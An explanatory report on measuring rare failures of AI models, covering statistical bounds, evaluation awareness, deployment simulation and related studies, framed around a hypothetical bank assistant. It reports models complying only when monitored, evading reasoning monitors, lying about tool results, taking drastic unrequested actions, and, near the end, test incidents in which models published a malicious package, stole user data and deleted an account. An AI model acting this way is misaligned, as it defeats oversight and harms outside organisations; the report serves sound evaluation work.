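The calculations so far apply only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries, whether Kaur compared their words or their embeddings.

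This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which is unsurprising because they were meant to represent attacks. They might still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

A clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate on another, unless the tester assumes something that links the two. Suppose a model fails on every input in some set *A* and on no others. It will almost certainly pass a test that almost never draws from *A*, but if nearly all real inputs come from *A*, it will fail nearly all the time in use.

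One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test, and that the model fails on each kind equally often in both. The failure rate in use is then at most *c* times the rate in the test. If the bank can justify *c* = 10, its bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7% for real use. But if customers upload files and the test contains no uploads, no value of *c* is large enough, and the bank has no bound. It could add uploads to the test or limit its claim to conversations without them.

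### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with no violations can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to forecast the worst failure among many more inputs than they test. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
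2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer prompts.

The straight line means that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 prompts, and the worst 1 in 100 have a leak probability of at least 10⁻⁵, while the worst 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *p* has shrunk from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. The next three tenfold steps take it to 3.2, 2.56 and 2.05, so the worst prompt in a million should leak about 0.9% of the time.

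Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried in their main experiment on worst queries, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

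These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute from the model's token probabilities but misses other wordings. They also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, with attackers who did not adapt. The main assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

The method assumes that the highest scores keep following a straight line and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when these assumptions fail. They forecast how likely eleven open models were to begin a reply with an offensive word, using prompts marked as toxic in a collection of real chats. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for every model. At the deployment size where each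 model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Jones and colleagues used much larger samples, so forecasts from larger tests might be more accurate.

Another of their experiments, closer to the bank's problem, shows that forecasting can't make up for a kind of attack missing from the test. They told a small model never to reveal a password and tried to extract it with five families of prompt. The strongest family made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none from it, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 50. When the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts only from the other four, the typical error grew to a factor of about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70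 cases.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecasts become accurate. In the original password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. They also recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but their test was easier than one using entirely new requests. They wrote 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests and split the versions at random, so most of the unseen queries were rewordings of requests in the test set.

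### Measuring a very small probability

The first step of Jones and colleagues' method requires many sampled responses when a prompt leads to a violation only once in 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a violation. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

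They also found that harmless changes of wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability was about 1 in a million, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to other prompts, even those with the same meaning.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often rare failures occur by partly undoing and then reversing the effects of safety training. In one example, they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. In 2,000 runs, usually neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one failed, so an ordinary test could not show whether the training had helped. They pushed the model's token probabilities in the opposite direction to the training until failures became common. They then measured the failure rate, calculated how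 quickly it was changing, and extrapolated back to the original and fine-tuned models.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. It needs the full token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning, so the bank could use it only with a model whose weights it holds. It measures failures only on chosen prompts, so it can't reveal failures on a kind of input that nobody has tried.

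### What to report with a clean result

Kaur reviewed nine reports by frontier developers and found only one harm rate published with both an exact number of violations and an exact number of trials. None gave the information about clustering needed to interpret it. Kaur's reporting template asks for both, along with the test's performance on a positive control and the differences between the test and real use. For the bank's 520 prompts, the main entries might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

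| What to report | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and attacker | No disclosure of another customer's data to a customer with an ordinary account |
| Procedure and unit | Fixed prompts with one response each; one prompt is one trial |
| Violations and trials | 0 of 520 |
| Clustering | 52 templates with ten prompts each; *ρ* = 0.1, estimated from an earlier version |
| 95% upper bound | 0.57% if the prompts are independent; 0.82% allowing for clustering |
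| Judge's false negative rate | 20%, which raises the second bound to 1.0% |
| Positive control | The same prompts produced 26 leaks in an early version |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.77 for a rate of 0.1% against 0.05%, if the prompts are independent |
| Held-out attack families | Mean violation rate 7.5%, worst 30%, in assistants trained without each family |
| Differences from real use | No uploaded files |
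| Claim | At 95% confidence, the assistant leaks on no more than 1.0% of prompts like these |

Before it runs the test, the bank should choose which rates it wants to distinguish and what evidence it requires. It should record red-team campaigns separately, with the number of independent campaigns, the effort spent on each, and how often the same procedure found the leak in the positive control.

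## Whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test

The bound the bank calculated from its 520 clean prompts assumes that the assistant treats a test prompt as it would treat the same words from a customer. But the test database contains invented customers, and some of the test requests are unlike anything a real customer would send. If these cues make the assistant more careful, every test of its behaviour will make it look safer than it is.

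More test prompts won't solve this problem. Suppose the assistant leaks at a rate *r*ₜ in conversations it takes for tests and at a higher rate *r*ᵣ in conversations it takes for real. It takes a share *a* of the test conversations for tests, and makes the same judgement, wrongly, about a share *b* of the real ones. Then:

measured leak rate = *a* × *r*ₜ + (1 − *a*) × *r*ᵣ

leak rate in use = *b* × *r*ₜ + (1 − *b*) × *r*ᵣ

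difference = (*a* − *b*) × (*r*ᵣ − *r*ₜ)

For example, if *a* is 90%, *b* is 10%, *r*ₜ is 0.1% and *r*ᵣ is 2%, the measured rate is 0.29% and the rate in use is 1.81%, over six times higher. Testing with ten times as many prompts would make the estimate of 0.29% more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.81%.

The difference is zero if the assistant can't tell tests from real conversations (*a* = *b*), or if it can but behaves the same way in both (*r*ₜ = *r*ᵣ). Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model says so.

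### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluators need to measure separately whether a model recognises a test, whether it mentions the test, and whether it changes its behaviour, because each can happen without the next.

To measure whether a model says it is being tested, researchers usually have a second model search its written reasoning for such remarks. This leaves the conversation unchanged, but it misses any recognition that the model doesn't state. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had six open models answer each of 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. Yet a simple probe of each model's internal activity could tell benchmark questions from real users' messages, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The probe's score for a question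 correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test (below 0.19 for every model). The probe may partly have detected differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

Researchers can measure recognition by asking a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models, 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of three commercial families did best in its family.

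The method can be biased by the choice of questions and the source of the real transcripts. Questions that work well on one model can underestimate another model's ability by up to 0.08 in AUC. In one experiment, all six models rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so testers should take the real transcripts from the same family as the model they are testing. The results also show only what a model can recognise when asked. It may never have considered that it was being tested during the original conversation.

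Researchers can find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, a technique called steering. They compare the activity produced by prompts that mention a real user with that produced by prompts that mention an evaluator, then shift the activity towards one or the other as the model responds. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the evaluator prompts, the average score for stated awareness of being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) combined steering with edits to the prompt and reported changed behaviour in about 71% of cases. The models it tested had under 14 billion parameters and relied mainly on a prompt's format to recognise tests. Strong steering can also damage a model, as when one of Heidari and colleagues' models began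 to return empty responses.

The most direct way to measure whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to run matched scenarios that differ only in a cue, such as a notice that somebody is monitoring the session. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it covers only the cues the tester thinks to vary.

### What developers report

Developers publish the results of such measurements in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) highlights two figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, the model identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A tester who counted only these unprompted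 mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

OpenAI tracks a broader behaviour that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or oversee its work. OpenAI considers this harmless in itself but necessary for getting around safeguards, and warns that it may not remain legible in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and advises readers to consider the findings on awareness as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counting how often a model says it is being tested is therefore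 becoming a less reliable measure of its awareness.

An evaluation can also stop altogether when a model often says it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, combined several of these measurements. The researchers tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would sabotage AI safety research. In each scenario, the model was a research assistant at an AI company, with a task it could quietly do badly. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the work would change the model itself, and whether a user was present. They used the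 auditing agent Petri, but gave the models a system prompt and tools that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

A model may suspect a test because the setting looks artificial or because the task is unusual. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They showed the three Claude models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time, so the simulated setting contained few cues that the models could use to recognise a test.

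When the simulated session was one of the sabotage scenarios, however, all three models picked it out more often than not, and their reasoning often described the situation as unusually sensitive. This kind of awareness may be unavoidable, but it does not always bias a test. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same tasks came up as often in real use, they would raise the same suspicion there. In that case, *a* would equal *b* in the formula above.

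Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, but each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. This makes the results for the two Opus models less certain, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a transcript's source affects how real it looks.

The researchers also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Without written reasoning, the early Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With written reasoning, the rates were 17.1% and 36.3%. The researchers found no mentions by GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning. Models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the scenario were real. Petri can rewind a conversation after a model mentions a test, so counting only the final version of the conversation understates the model's awareness. The researchers therefore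 also averaged over all versions.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some sessions, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. Two of the models often openly refused the research tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they might not have caught a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be detected.

### Training that rewards compliance under observation

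In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and the behaviour persisted through later safety training. But they taught the behaviour with demonstrations, so their experiment could not show whether it would arise or grow without them.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues investigated this with the open model Kimi K2.6 in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026). They first trained it to value helping as many people as possible, to treat rules as a means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. They never showed it an example of behaving well only when watched. They then used reinforcement learning in three simulated workplaces, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful to some users. The model was rewarded for following the rule, and every training session was monitored.

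A model that always followed the rule would earn the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored. This is the same ambiguity as in the CoinRun experiment. The researchers measured the result as the compliance rate in monitored sessions minus the rate in unmonitored ones, shown here in percentage points:

| Company rule | Before reinforcement learning | After, mean of four runs |
|---|---|---|
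| Recommend the more expensive plan | 10 | 95 |
| Do minimal work for users who don't pay | 1 | 61 |
| Withhold answers on certain topics | 18 | 43 |

The behaviour carried over to the other two workplaces whichever one the researchers used for training, with average gaps of 42 to 92 points. It also appeared when they changed the format of the information about monitoring. The results varied between runs, and in one run with the second rule the gap was only 2 points.

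The effect depended on the traits the researchers had chosen. After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without those traits showed no such behaviour in two of the three workplaces. It showed some in the third, but apparently because it was following the rule rather than reasoning about oversight. The procedure worked fully on one other model and partly on a second, but failed on the Nemotron models. The three workplaces were very similar, and the behaviour did not carry over to an independent benchmark about self-preservation. In one of its scenarios, the model misrepresented a recommendation to replace it in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards.

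Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that their model responded to information about whether anybody was monitoring the session, but showed almost no sign of recognising that it was being tested. A more realistic test would therefore not have exposed the problem unless some sessions also appeared unmonitored. If the bank's system prompt mentions that staff review conversations, the bank should run the same tests with and without that sentence. It could also reward good behaviour in training conversations that appear unmonitored, so that following the rule only when observed no longer earns full reward.

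### Evidence that awareness changes little

Other work suggests that awareness of being tested often has little effect. Donnelly and colleagues describe conflicting findings. In some experiments, steering a model's awareness or editing its reasoning about tests changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In others, adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

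In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found no sign that awareness of being tested had distorted the results for two small models. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on harmful medical advice and measured how much their answers to unrelated questions changed. Across 30 questions about self-interest, how much a question resembled a test was almost uncorrelated with how much the answers changed. In another condition, Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of an unmodified model. The model mentioned testing on 75% of the questions, compared with 11% to 15% in most other conditions, but its behaviour did not change.

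Kaplan does not claim to have ruled out an effect. Two judges rated the questions 6 out of 7, on average, for resembling a test, so the ratings may have varied too little to reveal a correlation. The 75% figure is also ambiguous, since the model may have ignored the harmful examples because it suspected a test.

These findings could be consistent with the evidence that awareness matters. If researchers delete a statement about testing from a model's reasoning, the model may still recognise the test. Awareness also can't improve how well a model keeps a rule if it would keep the rule anyway. Awareness may matter only when a rule conflicts with another trained aim, as it did for Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' model. Some models may become more careful in a test and others less, because nothing real is at stake, in which case an average over models would show little change.

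To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to compare matched scenarios in which a rule conflicts with another aim. They would vary the cues that reveal a test, confirm on separate copies of the conversations that this changes recognition, and score behaviour the same way throughout. They would also need a positive control, such as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' model, to show that the comparison can detect an effect. If recognition changed but behaviour didn't, awareness would matter little for those models. If behaviour also changed, but deleting statements from the reasoning made no difference, the statements would be a poor measure of recognition.

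The bank could run a small version of this comparison. Suppose it writes 400 scenarios in two versions, one with customer names like "Test User 14" and round balances, and the other with ordinary-looking accounts. The assistant leaks in 4 scenarios with the obvious cues and in 12 without them. It leaks in both versions of two scenarios, only with the cues in two, and only without them in ten. If the cues made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen about 4% of the time. This would be moderate evidence that the assistant behaves better when a test is obvious, and a good reason to repeat the comparison with more scenarios.

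### Making audits more realistic

A model's awareness of being tested is less likely to distort the results if the test is harder to recognise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of making Petri's audits more realistic. In the first, a copy of the target model criticised each action the auditor planned. The auditor then wrote several revised versions, and the copy chose the one that looked most like real use.

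The researchers then gave the target model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. The table shows how often it did:

| Target model | Standard audit | Audit with revised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
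| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The audits became more realistic for every model but remained easy to recognise as tests. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the target's judgement both guided the revisions and measured the result.

The second method ran the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code. In coding scenarios, this raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant. Combining the two methods worked best, with GPT-5.5 reaching 9%. But when the researchers recreated real coding tasks and compared the audits with the original sessions, the best rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 was still under 20%. Unusual tasks are therefore not the only feature that distinguishes audits from real use.

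Revising every action is expensive. For a similar cost, the auditor could have had 235 turns with the target instead of 30. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran these longer audits, which found more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. They recommend the longer audits for finding as many problems as possible, and the shorter, more realistic ones when a tester worries that the model is changing its behaviour to pass the test.

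Making the audits more realistic also raised scores for concerning behaviour in three of the models but lowered them for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in standard audits had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits rarely created the conditions that provoked it. The revisions sometimes moved an audit away from its intended subject, especially with GPT-5.5. Because the scenarios changed too, the changes in score can't show how much recognising a test affects behaviour. The bank could avoid some of this difficulty by replaying real conversations instead of inventing new ones.

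### Detecting recognition that the model does not state

An internal check could in principle detect when a model has recognised a test but not said so. To find out whether such checks work, researchers need to know when this has happened, and they cannot tell with an ordinary model. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning testing in its reasoning.

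The symbol appeared in over 99% of answers to two exam-style benchmarks but in only 5% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests. When the system prompt said that the model was under evaluation, the rate on harmful requests rose to 94%. When the prompt said that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset. The symbol therefore tracked the idea of a test reasonably well, but when the prompt didn't mention evaluation, the model recognised exam questions far better than safety tests.

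Donnelly and colleagues then tried to use the model's internal activity to predict the symbol before it appeared. They tested three kinds of detector: simple probes, a method that translates the activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity. On four sets of prompts, the best versions had median AUCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively, and each did little better than guessing on at least one set. The researchers had built all the detectors from the original Qwen model, because a developer looking for silent recognition would have no labelled examples of it.

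Steering the model's activity towards real use was also only a partial remedy, as the symbol still appeared in 91% of answers to one of the exam-style benchmarks. The evidence comes from one model with an artificial signal, but the model relied on conspicuous cues, so this should have been an easy case. For now, the bank should not treat a reassuring result from an internal probe as proof that its assistant hasn't recognised the test.

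### Testing how easily a constraint gives way

Internal checks can also miss that a constraint is fragile. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, modified three small open models so that they still refused harmful requests but complied after a slight change to their internal activity. On direct harmful requests, the modified models were at least as safe as the originals. Jailbreaks succeeded more often on one modified model and less often on another, so they did not reliably reveal the change. A probe trained on the original models gave both versions almost identical scores.

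The difference between the modified and original models appeared when the researchers intervened. When trained on harmful examples, the modified models complied with 80% of harmful requests within five training steps, while the originals took an average of 10, 17 and 25 steps. Small targeted changes to internal activity made the modified models give harmful answers to 54% to 86% of prompts, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals. Random changes of the same size never produced harmful answers to more than 12% of prompts.

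Jiang and colleagues built this weakness deliberately, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces it. None of the four released models with safety training that they examined showed a large weakness of this kind. Their method requires access to the weights, so the bank could use it only on a model that it hosts itself. The method would be most useful if the bank planned to fine-tune that model later, because a constraint that passes every test today could fail after very little further training.

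## Comparing test results with behaviour in deployment

The bank's clean result covers only conversations like its 520 test prompts, but its directors want to know how many leaks to expect from real customers. The answer depends on how real use differs from the tests:

| What differs | In the bank's tests | In real use | Likely effect on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of requests | Mostly attempts to get another customer's data | Mostly questions about charges and balances | Lower |
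| Length | One message and one reply | Sometimes dozens of messages | Higher |
| Tools | Invented customers, and payments that go nowhere | Real accounts and real payments | Unclear, but each leak harms somebody |
| System prompt | The version in force on the day of the test | Staff edit it for new products and offers | Either way |
| Added safeguards | Switched off | Filters, message limits and account locks | Lower |
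| Attackers | Fixed prompts, or testers with 300 hours | People with as much time as they like, who share what works | Higher |

Nobody knows the size of these effects in advance, so the bank can't adjust its test result by a single factor. But it can remove several of the differences by building a test from real conversations.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method has six steps:

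1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the model that grades each kind.
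5. Use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast for real use.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

If the graders changed between steps 5 and 6, nobody could tell whether the model's behaviour or the measurement had changed.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing forbidden sexual content or lying about what a tool had returned. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime, but before looking at the outcomes. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

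### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only forbidden content, where 13 misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the six wrong predictions from the Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the measured rate was 0.0% for every model and so could not show a change. With smaller changes included, the scores were closer, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 and the Challenging Prompts on 16.

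The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

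Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of violations. The simulation did better than repeating the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it had not. The result for the 11 cases overstates the simulation's advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on cases chosen for having changed. But a developer most needs warning of large changes, and the simulation sometimes predicted them. For example, GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

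The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate in deployment was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been much closer.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. If *f* is the original forecast, *s* is the rate in this second simulation and *r* is the real rate, then:

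*f* / *r* = (*f* / *s*) × (*s* / *r*)

The ratio *f* / *s* measures the effect of the conversation mix, because only the conversations differ. The ratio *s* / *r* measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same. The two errors can partly cancel out.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. The mix of conversations still matters, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. The bank should therefore replay its most recent conversations.

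The simulation would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers found it in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample of this size, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. If the audit is as sensitive as they assumed, the result is evidence against new misbehaviour at or above that rate.

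### Test recognition, tools and public data

Because the conversations are real, the model has little reason to suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of the traditional tests. Test awareness should therefore distort the results only slightly. It is a bigger problem in ordinary audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own analysis linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

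Tools make a realistic simulation much harder. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model worked without these aids and 49.5% of the time when the second model had them. Random guessing would give 50%. The original session helps less when the unreleased model takes a different path, which is also when its behaviour is most likely to have changed.

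A bank releasing its first assistant has no earlier assistant conversations to replay, but it could replay chats between customers and its human staff, using a read-only copy of the accounts and simulated payments. Results with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, suggest that an imperfect substitute is still useful. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. Outside researchers can therefore use public data to make rough forecasts for chat models, but nobody has shown that this works for agents.

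### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

A simulation can reveal only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and describes the method as an addition to red teaming, not a replacement.

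Deliberate misuse is another problem because attackers adapt to the model, so conversations with an old model may not include the attacks people try on a new one. The simulation also generates only one reply, so it can't show what happens when a determined person reads a refusal and tries again. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement, but they were forecasting overall rates, not how often persistent attackers succeed.

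The study also left out business accounts, software that connects to the model directly, temporary chats, and all conversations with file attachments. If the bank left out attachments too, it would miss the uploaded-file attacks, which had the highest violation rate in its cross-validation.

### Combining ordinary and hostile traffic

The bank can use the simulation to estimate leaks in ordinary conversations and its attack tests to estimate leaks in hostile ones. If hostile conversations make up a share *h* of the total, with a leak rate *r*ₕ, and ordinary ones have a leak rate *r*ₒ, then:

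overall leak rate = (1 − *h*) × *r*ₒ + *h* × *r*ₕ

As an illustration, suppose the bank replays 200,000 ordinary conversations and finds 40 leaks, a rate of 0.02%. For hostile conversations, it uses the results from leaving out one attack family at a time. The mean of 7.5% applies if attackers spread themselves evenly over the five families, and the worst rate of 30% applies if they all settle on uploaded files. For a million conversations a month, the expected number of leaks is:

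| Hostile share | Leaks in ordinary conversations | Leaks in hostile ones at 7.5% | Leaks in hostile ones at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 75 | 300 |
| 1% | 198 | 750 | 3,000 |

The hostile share matters more than any other figure in the table, and it is the one the bank knows least about. Records of past fraud attempts would give a rough starting figure, but the share could rise suddenly if someone publishes a working attack. The hostile leak rates are also uncertain, because they come from assistants that were each trained on only four of the five attack families.

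The bank should remove known attacks from the replayed conversations to avoid counting them twice. It should also report accidental leaks separately from leaks to attackers, because they do different amounts of harm. A customer who sees a stranger's balance may never think of it again, but someone who has spent a week trying to find a former partner's address will use it. For attackers this persistent, the success rate of whole red-team campaigns is a better guide to the risk than the leak rate per conversation.

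### When a closed test turns out to be open

Developers can also be wrong about whether a test is isolated from the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of text in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The tests also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models.

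Anthropic's assessment of the incidents describes what the models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
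- An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised that the system was real. In most reruns from that part of the session, it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by mistake and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's machine.

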